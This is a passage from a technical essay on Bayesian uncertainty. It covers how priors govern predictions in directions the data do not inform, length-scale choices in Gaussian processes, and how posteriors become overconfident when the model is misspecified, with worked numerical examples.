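Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the prior stops mattering as data accumulate. The theorem requires different parameter values to give different distributions for the data, and many ordinary datasets don't meet this condition. If two parameter values give every training observation the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihood, so their relative plausibility stays the same as in the prior. The modeller's choice of prior then sets the variance of any prediction that depends on which of the two is right.

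### An input that never varies in training

Add a second input $z$ to the hand-worked regression, so that $y = wx + vz + \varepsilon$, with independent Gaussian priors of variance 1 on both slopes. Suppose $z$ is zero in all ten training examples, like a pixel that is black in every training image. The slope $v$ then always appears multiplied by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. The posterior variance of $w$ is 0.1, as before, but the posterior variance of $v$ is still 1, and

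$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, z, D) = 1 + 0.1x^2 + z^2$$

At $x = 1$ and $z = 3$, the predictive variance is 10.1, of which 9 comes directly from the prior on $v$. Modellers with other priors on $v$ would get very different answers from the same data.

| Prior variance of $v$ | Predictive variance at $x = 1$, $z = 0$ | Predictive variance at $x = 1$, $z = 3$ | 95% interval at $x = 1$, $z = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
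| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.11 | ± 2.06 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.1 | ± 6.23 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 901 | ± 58.8 |

All three modellers give any training set with $z = 0$ the same probability, so no amount of such data can favour one of them over the others. The modeller in the first row has a small variance at $z = 3$ because they assumed from the start that $v$ was close to zero. A variance that was small because of evidence would look exactly the same, so they get no warning that theirs comes from the assumption.

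Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove a general version for linear models. If the model has $k$ parameters and only $n < k$ observations, and the prior has the same variance in every direction, then the posterior variance equals the prior variance in $k - n$ directions. A direction here is a combination of parameters that change together. To count the directions that the data do determine, they use a quantity from MacKay called the effective dimensionality. For noise variance 1 and prior variance $\alpha^2$ it is

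$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 1/\alpha^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of summed squares and products of the inputs. In the example the eigenvalues are 9 and 0, so the effective dimensionality is 9/10 + 0 = 0.9. The ten observations have determined nine tenths of one parameter, out of two.

An uninformed direction can be a combination of parameters. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) illustrates this with a straight line, with slope $\theta_1$ and intercept $\theta_2$, fitted to the single point $x = 1/3$, $y = 1$. Every line through the point fits perfectly, so every solution of $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2 = 3$ does too. The prior alone controls how far the posterior spreads along this set of solutions, while the likelihood controls its spread away from the set. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise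 variance of 0.01, the parameter variance is 0.01 at $x = 1/3$ and 84 at $x = 10$, and nearly all of the 84 comes from the prior.

Larger datasets have the same problem when two inputs always move together. If $z$ had equalled $x$ in all ten examples, the data would have constrained only the sum of the two slopes, not their difference. With prior variances of 1, the parameter variance would be 0.11 at $x = 1$, $z = 1$, but 2 at $x = 1$, $z = -1$, the same as before any data. Each value may be ordinary on its own, so checking the inputs one at a time would not reveal the problem.

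The thesis notes that the posterior matches the prior exactly only under a condition on the prior, which holds, for example, when the prior variance is equal in every direction. Otherwise, learning about one slope can change beliefs about another. Suppose $z$ is again always zero, but the modeller thinks the two slopes are probably similar and gives them a prior correlation of 0.9. Learning about $w$ now also changes beliefs about $v$, whose posterior variance falls to 0.27. At $x = 1$, $z = 3$, the predictive variance drops from 10.1 to 4.1, and the mean prediction moves from 1.8 to 6.7. The ten examples are the same as before and contain no evidence for the correlation, so the extra confidence again comes from the modeller's assumptions.

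### Length-scales and the return to the prior

In a Gaussian process, which has no slopes, the modeller makes the same kind of choice in the kernel. The general squared exponential kernel is $k(x, x') = \exp(-|x - x'|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length-scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their function values become nearly independent. The kernel used earlier had $\ell = 1$. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the function values at inputs 5 and 10 have practically no correlation when $\ell = 0.1$, but a correlation of 0.88 when $\ell = 10$.

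After one noise-free observation at 0, the variance of the function at a distance $d$ is $1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$.

| Length-scale | Variance at distance 1 | At distance 3 | At distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

Increasing the length-scale from 1 to 3 cuts the variance at distance 1 from 0.63 to 0.11 and narrows the 95% interval from ±1.56 to ±0.64. The observation is equally likely under either length-scale, because both kernels give the function value at 0 the same Gaussian distribution with variance 1. *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (Pramanick and Karvonen, 2026) describes the effects of a poorly chosen length-scale. If it is too short, the mean returns to the prior mean a short distance from the data, and the variance is too large. If it is too long, the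 model smooths over local features of the function, and the variance is too small.

Far enough from the data, the mean and variance return to their prior values, so the model predicts what it would have predicted with no data. The increased variance is often a sensible warning, but its size depends on the amplitude, which is the prior standard deviation of the function. If the true function reaches 20 at a distance of 10 from the data, a process with amplitude 1 will still have a 95% interval of ±1.96 around zero, with its variance already at the maximum.

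### What estimating the kernel changes

Most modellers do not pick the length-scale and amplitude by hand. They choose the values that make the observed data most probable. For noise-free observations $f$ at $n$ points with kernel matrix $K$, they maximise

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det K - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term is higher for kernels that fit the observed values well, while the second is lower for kernels flexible enough to have produced many other datasets.

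The observed values now affect the variance, which they didn't when the kernel was fixed. Write $K = a^2 C$, where $a$ is the amplitude and $C$ is the correlation matrix. For $n$ observed values $f$, the best $a^2$ is $f^\top C^{-1} f / n$, so doubling all the observed values multiplies every variance by four. As *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters* (2019) points out, the amplitude has no effect on the predictive mean, so checking the accuracy of point predictions can't show whether the amplitude is right. The same paper proves that, under its conditions, the predictive variance with estimated hyperparameters still shrinks to zero as observations fill the region.

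Estimating the length-scale by maximum likelihood can go badly wrong with few data. Suppose there are two noise-free observations, at inputs 0 and 1, and the amplitude is fixed at 1. If the observed values are equal, the likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows, so the estimate is infinite and the model predicts a constant function with zero variance everywhere. If the values are 1 and −1, the estimate is zero, and the variance at every unobserved input is the full prior variance of 1.

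The estimated length-scale can also grow without limit as the sample gets larger. Pramanick and Karvonen prove this for noise-free observations of a fixed function between −1 and 1 that contains no frequencies above some cutoff. The estimate eventually grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, both for maximum likelihood and for cross-validation, which scores each observation using a prediction from the rest. The guaranteed growth is slow, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ increases by a factor of only 1.7 between 100 observations and a million. The result also does not prove that the intervals are too narrow. Such a function is smoother than typical draws from the process at any length-scale, so there is no true length-scale for the estimate to approach.

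Plugging in a single estimate of the length-scale and amplitude also ignores the uncertainty about them, as *Gaussian process hyper-parameter estimation using parallel asymptotically independent Markov sampling* (2015) points out. *Learning Arbitrary Quantities of Interest from Expensive Black-Box Functions* (2019) adds that with few data the estimate can settle on a misleading local optimum. The alternative is to average over the posterior of the length-scale and amplitude, which takes more computation. Some work still holds these values fixed, including the analysis in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026).

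Suppose the single observation at 0 has the value 1, and the modeller thinks length-scales of 1 and 3 are equally likely. At distance 1, the two kernels predict means of 0.61 and 0.95. Averaging over them gives a predictive variance of 0.40, which is the average of their variances (0.37) plus the variance of their means (0.03). This is almost four times the variance from plugging in a length-scale of 3, but less than the 0.63 from plugging in 1. *Adaptive Gaussian process surrogates for Bayesian inference* (2018) cites reports that averaging gives wider bounds than plugging in, as one would expect if length-scale estimates tend to be too long.

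However, averaging needs a prior on the length-scale, and data that carry no information about the length-scale leave that prior unchanged. One noise-free observation has the same probability under every length-scale, so the "equally likely" in the example is still the modeller's assumption. The same problem arises at any sample size when an input $z$ stays at zero throughout training. If the kernel has a separate length-scale for $z$, the training data have the same probability whatever its value, so neither estimation nor averaging can determine it.

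### Whether more data must remove epistemic uncertainty

In the zero-input regression, a million more examples with $z = 0$ would not remove any of the 9 units of variance due to $v$. Most researchers would still call this variance epistemic, although many of them define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Kendall and Gal's 2017 definition, for example, was "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

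*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses this kind of case to prove that the definition conflicts with the standard measure, mutual information. In the proof, the input is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit $J$. At input 0, the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to $J$. At input 1, the label equals $J$. All the training examples have input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

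The training labels carry no information about $J$, so the prediction is even odds however many labels there are. Its entropy is $\log 2$, or one bit. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the label with certainty, so the expected entropy given $J$ is zero and the mutual information between the label and $J$ is $\log 2$. A single labelled example at input 1 determines $J$ and reduces the mutual information to zero.

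No classification of this uncertainty fits both the measure and the definition. The measure classifies it as entirely epistemic and gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero. But more training data never reduce it, so by the definition it would have to be aleatoric.

Young's solution is to ask which data someone could collect. This separates aleatoric uncertainty from uncertainty that more examples from the same source would remove and uncertainty that only examples from a different source would remove. At $x = 1$, $z = 3$, the regression's variance of 10.1 is the sum of 1 from noise, 0.1 that more examples with $z = 0$ would reduce, and 9 that only examples with other values of $z$ could reduce.

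The problem disappears once the training data include a few examples from the missing region, but Young shows that this can happen too slowly to help. If one training example in 10,000 has input 1, on average 90% of the uncertainty remains after 1,000 examples and 37% after 10,000. Sampling directly at input 1 is much faster, even if the labels there are noisy. When they match $J$ only 90% of the time, the mutual information starts at 0.37 nats, and ten examples at input 1 reduce its average to 0.006 nats or less.

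More data from the usual source can increase this kind of uncertainty. Young also considers two Gaussian processes that have different amplitudes outside the range −3 to 3 but are identical inside it, where all the training inputs lie, so the data provide no evidence about which process is correct. At input 4, the mutual information between the outcome and which process is correct rose from 0.0115 with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. Extra observations sharpen both processes' predictions at 4, and since those predictions scale with the amplitude, they become easier to tell apart.

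Candidate models can also agree where little is known. Young notes that two processes with the same amplitude but different length-scales give the same prediction far from the data, because both return to the same prior. In the table above, the processes with length-scales of 1 and 3 agree perfectly at distance 10 only because they share a prior.

Not everyone takes the definition so literally. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls uncertainty epistemic if more data, improved modelling or better theory could reduce it in principle. Young accepts that this looser definition avoids the contradiction, since some possible observation would reveal $J$, but argues that researchers build the literal one into their systems. They collect more data of the same kind when epistemic uncertainty is high, and they validate a measure by showing that it falls as the dataset grows. Some estimators include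 this decline in their formulas.

Young's reply is persuasive about validation but weaker against active learning, in which a system chooses the examples to label, because a system that can obtain the label at input 1 will resolve the question in one step. The criticism applies to systems that can draw examples only from the region their data already cover. The looser definition also has the drawback of making the category depend on what someone could measure or model.

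*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) describes the reverse of Young's case. The data determine the function completely, but the parameters remain uncertain. Rügamer studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the network has more units than the true function needs, two units can together produce the output of one. The first produces a share $c$ of the output if its weights are those of the original unit multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, and the second produces the remaining $1 - c$ if its weights are multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. The summed output and the sum of the squared weights are then the same as for the original unit, so neither the likelihood nor the density of a Gaussian prior with equal variances depends on $c$.

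With five inputs, the posterior standard deviation of $c$ is 0.19 even with infinite data. Rügamer also ran simulations on networks of exactly the right size, where the leftover uncertainty comes only from swapping units. As the sample grew from 64 to 16,384 observations, the variance of the weights stayed constant while the predictions converged to the true function.

Rügamer counts this leftover spread as epistemic uncertainty. It makes no difference to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because the parameter variance, defined as the variance of the mean prediction, is zero. But it matters for methods that work on the weights, such as those that protect important weights while a network learns a new task. An uninformed direction is dangerous for prediction when moving along it changes predictions elsewhere but not on the training data, as changing $v$ does. Maddox and colleagues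 found that in large trained networks, moving along the least determined directions hardly changed predictions on test inputs either, though test inputs are normally much more like the training data than $z = 3$ is.

### Prior sensitivity analysis

If the data cannot determine the prior, the modeller can still check how much the prediction depends on it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that a prior contains infinitely many probability judgements and that nobody has time to make them all carefully. Any prior the modeller uses is therefore an approximation, and the conclusions are only worth acting on if other reasonable approximations would lead to similar conclusions.

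An informal check is to try other priors that come to mind. In the zero-input regression, changing the prior variance of $v$ from 1 to 100 leaves the prediction at $z = 0$ unchanged but multiplies the predictive variance at $z = 3$ by 89. Such checks can also lead to a better prior. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found that networks learning by trial and error performed better with a heavier-tailed prior on their weights than with the usual Gaussian one.

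A global sensitivity analysis covers a whole class of priors. One standard class, called $\epsilon$-contamination, contains every mixture $(1 - \epsilon)\pi + \epsilon q$ of the original prior $\pi$ with some other distribution $q$. Suppose the modeller gives 99% of the weight to the Gaussian prior of variance 1 on $v$ and 1% to a Gaussian with variance 10,000. Since the data do not involve $v$, the posterior of $v$ is this same mixture, with variance 101, and the predictive variance at $x = 1$, $z = 3$ rises from 10.1 to 910.

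The original 95% interval for $v$, from −1.96 to 1.96, still has 94.1% of the posterior probability. A 1% contamination can never lower the interval's probability by more than one percentage point, but a wide enough $q$ can make the variance arbitrarily large. So in directions the data don't inform, the variance depends heavily on how much probability the prior gives to extreme values, and few people have firm opinions about that. Where the data do inform a parameter, Bayes' rule reweights the two parts of the mixture according to how well each predicted the observations.

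Local sensitivity analysis asks instead how fast the answer changes as the prior starts to move. If $\tau_w^2$ and $\tau_v^2$ are the prior variances of the two slopes, the predictive variance is

$$1 + \frac{x^2}{9 + 1/\tau_w^2} + z^2\tau_v^2$$

At $x = 1$, $z = 3$, with both prior variances at 1, the derivative of the predictive variance is 0.01 with respect to $\tau_w^2$ and 9 with respect to $\tau_v^2$. The predictive variance is therefore 900 times as sensitive to the prior variance of the slope that the data did not inform as to that of the other slope. The derivative takes little computation, but it describes only small changes in the prior, so it may not predict the effect of a very different one.

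These analyses can show which observation would make the choice of prior unimportant, though none of them can identify the right prior. One more training example, at $x = 0$ and $z = 3$, raises the precision of $v$ by 9. The predictive variance at $x = 1$, $z = 3$ then becomes 2.0 for the modeller with prior variance 1 and 2.1 for the one with prior variance 100.

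## What happens to the variance when the model is wrong

When a model is misspecified, more data narrow the posterior around the best-fitting parameter value, but the predictions keep whatever error that value produces. If a prediction is uncertain only because the data contain no information about one slope, a single well-chosen observation can resolve the uncertainty.

### Why the posterior settles on the best-fitting parameter

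In the earlier coin example, the modeller allows only two values for the chance of heads, 0.5 and 0.8, but the true chance is 0.7. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Starting from even odds, 70 heads and 30 tails bring the odds to about 224 to 1. After 700 heads and 300 tails, they are above $10^{23}$ to 1. The variance of the chance of heads falls from 0.0225 under the prior to 0.0004 after 100 tosses and practically to zero after 1,000. Meanwhile, the predicted chance of heads approaches 0.8, an error of 0.1 that more tosses will not correct.

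The same thing happens with any number of parameter values. The log odds between two of them change with each observation by the difference in log-likelihood, and over many observations the average change approaches the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. Write $K(w)$ for the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model with parameter $w$, and $K^*$ for its smallest value. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, summarise the result as

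$$p(w \mid D) \approx p(w)\, e^{-n(K(w) - K^*)}$$

so every parameter value that fits worse than the best loses probability exponentially fast. For the coin, $K$ is 0.028 at 0.8 and 0.082 at 0.5. A hundred tosses multiply the gap by 100, which gives the log odds of 5.4 found above.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one parameter value. It need not settle within that set. If a model allowed only 0.5 and 0.8 as the chance of heads, and the true chance were about 0.661, the two values would fit equally well and the log odds between them would wander up and down with no trend. After 10,000 tosses, there would be about a 94% chance that one of the values had a posterior probability above 99%. Which one it was would depend on luck, and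 later tosses could reverse it.

Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior of a wrong model converges to a single value, and found that mild assumptions are enough for the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) studied the rate of convergence in models with infinitely many parameters. Some wrong models, however, do not settle on their best-fitting parameter with any realistic amount of data.

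"Best-fitting" here means best in average log score, which may not be what the modeller cares about. Gelman and Shalizi note that the best-fitting value can be far off for a parameter of scientific interest and need not give the best predictions. Jewson adds that the log score is very sensitive to outliers, because the loss goes to infinity as the probability given to an observation goes to zero. Suppose 99% of readings scatter around 0 and a faulty sensor records the other 1% as 100. In a Gaussian model with a fixed variance, the best-fitting mean is 1, which describes neither group.

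### The posterior covariance and the sandwich covariance

When the model is right, credible intervals have the correct coverage in large samples because the posterior variance matches the sampling variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior of a wrong model still approaches a Gaussian centred on $\hat w$, but its variance generally differs from the sampling variance of $\hat w$.

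The mismatch involves two matrices. Both are averages over the true distribution of one observation, at the best-fitting parameter $w^*$:

$$H = -\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(y \mid w^*)\big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid w^*)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid w^*)^\top\big]$$

$H$ is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. $J$ is the covariance matrix of its slope, since the slope averages zero at $w^*$. For $n$ independent observations,

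$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1}, \qquad \text{covariance of } \hat w \approx \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

Statisticians call $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$ the sandwich covariance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$.

As in a correct model, the posterior covariance depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood near its peak. The sampling covariance also depends on how much the slopes vary between datasets. At $w^*$, the slopes of the $n$ observations add up to a random vector with covariance $nJ$. The total slope is zero at the estimate $\hat w$, and a small step $\delta$ away from $w^*$ changes it by about $-nH\delta$. So $\hat w - w^*$ is approximately the total slope at $w^*$ multiplied by $H^{-1}/n$, and its covariance is $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$.

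When the model is correct, $H$ and $J$ both equal the Fisher information, so the posterior and sampling covariances agree. With a single parameter, the sampling variance is $J/H$ times the posterior variance. The posterior is too narrow when $J$ is larger than $H$ and too wide when $J$ is smaller.

| $J/H$ | Large-sample coverage of a 95% credible interval for the best-fitting value |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 99.99% |
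| 1/2 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 25 | 30% |
| 100 | 16% |

With several parameters, the same posterior can be too narrow for one of them and too wide for another.

The table omits sample size because both variances shrink like $1/n$. A badly chosen prior is usually a milder problem than a wrong likelihood. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate but, as Jewson notes, more data generally doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong likelihood.

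According to Bochkina, when the true model is unknown, no unbiased estimator of the best-fitting parameter can have a variance below the sandwich covariance. A posterior narrower than this implies more precision than any such estimator can achieve.

The theorem requires some regularity conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists them for independent observations: a differentiable log-likelihood that doesn't change too fast near $w^*$, a quadratic approximation to the expected log-likelihood, an invertible $H$, and tests that can separate $w^*$ from distant parameters. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log prior are both concave.

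Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, extended the result to some dependent data and to models in which the log-likelihood can change too fast for the 2012 conditions. They were motivated by cosmology, where researchers replace complicated models of the early universe with Gaussian approximations because the exact likelihood takes too long to compute. Published error bars for the expansion rate of the universe do not overlap, and it is hard to tell whether the models or statistical error is the cause. Koers and colleagues show that if the approximation has the correct means and covariances, the posterior still converges to the true parameter at the usual rate, but its credible intervals can be too narrow or too wide.

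### A Gaussian with the wrong variance

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the theorem with a very simple wrong model. In the model, observations are Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, but their true variance is different, say 4. The best-fitting value of $\theta$ is still the true mean, so the model is wrong only about the noise. The curvature $H$ is 1 because the model's variance is 1. The slope's variance $J$ is 4 because the slope is an observation's deviation from the mean.

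With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the mean is $\bar y \pm 1.96/\sqrt n$, where $\bar y$ is the average of the observations. The standard deviation of $\bar y$ is really $2/\sqrt n$, so the interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side and contains the true mean 67% of the time.

Predictions of a new observation are just as overconfident. The predictive variance is $1 + 1/n$, of which $1/n$ is parameter variance, while the average squared distance between a new observation and $\bar y$ is $4 + 4/n$. This is four times the predictive variance at every sample size, so the predictive interval also has 67% coverage for any $n$. Had the true variance been 1/4, both intervals would have had 99.99% coverage, and a user would have rejected predictions that were good enough.

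This mistake is easy to fix by estimating the noise variance from the data. The next model does worse, even though its noise variance is correct from the start.

### Observations that are not independent

Suppose 100 observations each have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. This could happen if one instrument took all the readings and its calibration error has variance 0.1, leaving 0.9 for the separate error in each reading. The modeller knows the variance is 1 but treats the readings as independent.

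Under independence the average has variance 1/100. Its real variance is

$$\frac{1 + 99 \times 0.1}{100} = 0.109$$

which is 10.9 times as large. The credible interval of ±0.196 reaches only 0.59 real standard deviations to each side, and it contains the true mean 45% of the time. The 100 readings are worth about nine independent ones.

| Readings | Posterior standard deviation | Real standard deviation of the average | Coverage |
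|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.436 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.330 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.318 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 5% |

Coverage gets worse here as data accumulate, which couldn't happen under the conditions of Koers and colleagues' theorem. The theorem covers dependent data only if the total slope of the log-likelihood grows no faster than $\sqrt n$, and a calibration error shared by every reading makes the slope grow like $n$. The average then converges to the true mean plus the calibration error, and the posterior concentrates on that value. If the correlation instead halved with each step between readings, as it might for measurements taken in sequence, the variance of the average would level off at three times the assumed value and coverage would level off at 74%.

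The error in the model has little effect on the coverage of individual predictions, because nearly all the predictive variance is noise variance, which the modeller got right. The 95% predictive interval has 96% coverage for one more reading from the same instrument, and 94% for a reading from a different instrument with its own calibration error. But if someone uses the model to predict the average of 100 readings from a different instrument, the coverage is again 45%, because the calibration error doesn't average out. Similarly, an insurer who prices policies one at a time may have good intervals for each policy and still be badly wrong about the year's total claims.

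The modeller also can't detect the problem from one instrument's readings, because they scatter independently around a shifted centre with variance 0.9, just as independent readings with a different mean would. If the modeller estimates the noise variance, the estimate will be about 0.9, which makes the interval slightly narrower and reduces its coverage to 43%. Only readings from a second instrument, or outside knowledge of how the first one works, could reveal the shared error.

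### A straight line fitted to a curve

In the two examples so far, the model has the right form for the mean, but more often the form is wrong. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and 1,000 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The modeller fits a straight line and estimates the noise variance.

The best-fitting line is $y = x - 1/6$. It runs below the curve at both ends of the range and above it in the middle, crossing it at about $x = 0.21$ and $x = 0.79$. The average squared gap between the line and the curve is 1/180, or 0.0056. The model can only treat this gap as noise, so the estimated noise variance is the true 0.01 plus 0.0056, which gives a standard deviation of 0.125. With 1,000 observations the posterior is very narrow, so the predictive standard deviation inside the training range is only slightly more than 0.125.

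| $x$ | Predicted mean | True mean | Predictive standard deviation | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.83 | 9 | 0.129 | 0% |

Averaged over the training range, the intervals have about 95% coverage, so they would look calibrated to anyone who tested them on fresh data from that range and counted only the overall share of hits. The predictive variance is about right on average but wrong at nearly every input. It hardly changes as the input goes from 0 to 1, so a user can't use it to tell which predictions to trust.

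At $x = 3$ the model predicts 2.83 ± 0.13 (one standard deviation) and the truth is 9, about 48 standard deviations away. The parameter variance correctly grows with distance from the data, but with 1,000 observations it is still only 0.0012 at $x = 3$, or 7% of the predictive variance. It is small because it measures only uncertainty about the best-fitting line, which the data determine very precisely. With 10,000 observations the predictive standard deviation at $x = 3$ would fall to 0.125 and the error would still be 6.17.

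The sandwich covariance hardly helps, because it corrects the uncertainty about which line fits best, and the error comes from using a linear model. The slope's sampling variance is 1.2 times its posterior variance, so a 95% credible interval for the best-fitting slope covers it 93% of the time. Replacing the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance would raise the predictive standard deviation at $x = 3$ from 0.129 to 0.130.

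The split between noise and parameter variance is misleading here too. More than a third of the estimated noise variance comes from curvature that the model leaves out, and a modeller could remove that part by adding $x^2$ as an input. Someone who reads "aleatoric" as "irreducible" would see no reason to add it.

When no setting of a model's parameters fits the data, a Bayesian posterior still becomes surer of the best-fitting setting as measurements accumulate. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* that this is far from what scientists mean by uncertainty. They note that the Standard Model of particle physics does not correctly predict the magnetic moment of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. More measurements of the same kind do not make physicists surer of their predictions, because no setting of the parameters fits.

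### Beliefs about the best-fitting parameter

In the usual interpretation, the posterior gives the probability that each parameter value is the true one. A modeller who knows that none of the values is true should give each one probability zero, both before and after seeing the data. It is then unclear what a posterior standard deviation of 0.03 describes. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) quotes the statistician Michael Goldstein's 1981 verdict that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

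Their own answer is to reinterpret the probabilities. Even if no parameter value is true, one usually fits best, and the prior can express beliefs about which one it is. In the coin example, the posterior odds of 224 to 1 would then be odds that 0.8 is closer to the truth than 0.5, a claim that is true and well supported by the data.

They still need a reason to update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, because its usual justification assumes a true likelihood. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Let $\ell(w, D)$ be the loss of parameter $w$ on the data and $\pi$ the prior. Among all distributions $\nu$ over the parameters, they choose the one that minimises

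$$\int \ell(w, D)\, \nu(w)\, dw + \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi)$$

Minimising only the loss term would put all the probability on the parameter with the lowest loss, and minimising only the KL term would leave the prior unchanged. The minimiser of the sum is proportional to $\pi(w)\, e^{-\ell(w, D)}$, which is Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues prove that the penalty must be the KL divergence if updating on two batches of data in turn is to give the same result as updating on both at once.

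The argument also works for other losses. The median of a population minimises the expected absolute error, so someone interested only in the median can update beliefs about it without modelling the rest of the distribution. Bissiri and colleagues similarly looked for genetic markers associated with survival among 918 colon cancer patients without having to model how the baseline risk changes over time.

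The posterior of a wrong model can therefore be read as describing uncertainty about the best-fitting parameters, but its stated probabilities can still be badly off. In the Gaussian example with true variance 4, the 95% interval misses the best-fitting mean a third of the time. Jewson's review makes the general point that the minimisation defining the best fit doesn't guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful.

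Part of the trouble is the scale of the loss. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) explains that a probability density has to integrate to one, but a loss can be multiplied by any positive number without changing which parameter minimises it. The multiplier does change the width of the posterior. Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to set it for general losses, but they fix it at 1 when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, even if the model is wrong. Their requirement about batches can't justify this, since it holds for any multiplier. In the Gaussian example, a multiplier of 1/4 would give a posterior variance of $4/n$ and correct coverage. Many proposed remedies for wrong models are ways to choose a good multiplier.

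McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, object to calling the result a belief. They prove that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a "decision posterior", a rule for choosing parameters at random after seeing the data. Minimising expected loss alone would put all the probability on one value, so the spread of a decision posterior has to come from the penalty for moving away from the prior. They add that comparing models by their normalising constants is then arbitrary, because adding a data-only term to the loss changes the constant but not the posterior.

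The log-likelihood of a wrong model passes their test, so its posterior counts as a belief. But it is the belief of someone certain that the model is true, and a modeller who knows the model is wrong doesn't hold it. The test checks only the form of the belief, so Goldstein's question about what the modeller should make of it stays open.

McLatchie and colleagues raise a different objection, which I find the most damaging for anyone who wants predictions. The loss term scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, whereas a prediction averages the parameter values' distributions before it is compared with the outcome. In the coin example, giving probability 2/3 to 0.8 and 1/3 to 0.5 would predict heads with probability exactly 0.7. In the Gaussian example, spreading $\theta$ around the true mean with a variance of 3 would give new observations a predictive variance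 of exactly 4. Both averages can be formed within the wrong model, but Bayes' rule moves away from them as data accumulate, because the other parameter values in the mixture fit worse than the best one. McLatchie and colleagues propose scoring the averaged prediction instead, which means giving up the requirement about batches.

### Models as tools to be checked

Gelman and Shalizi also start from the fact that the models are false, but they draw a more practical conclusion, that models should be checked against data. They follow the statistician George Box, who argued for such checks and wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong. They say that in their own field, social science, a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any model in use.

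They describe the difficulty as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for getting an agent to act in someone else's interest. The agent is an idealised Bayesian who is certain that one of the model's parameter values is true, and so can never discover that the whole model is wrong. The principal is the statistician, who knows that the model is an approximation and has to check it from outside. Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses doesn't help much, because someone would have to say how probable the data are under it, and the probability they chose would change the posterior substantially.

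The recommended check is to simulate new datasets from the posterior predictive distribution and compare them with the real one. If the real data have a feature that almost never appears in the simulations, the model is missing something, and the feature often suggests what is missing. For the straight line fitted to $y = x^2$, the 100 observations with $x$ below 0.1 lie on average 0.12 above the line. Under the model, the standard deviation of that average is 0.0125, so a plot of the residuals would clearly show the curvature.

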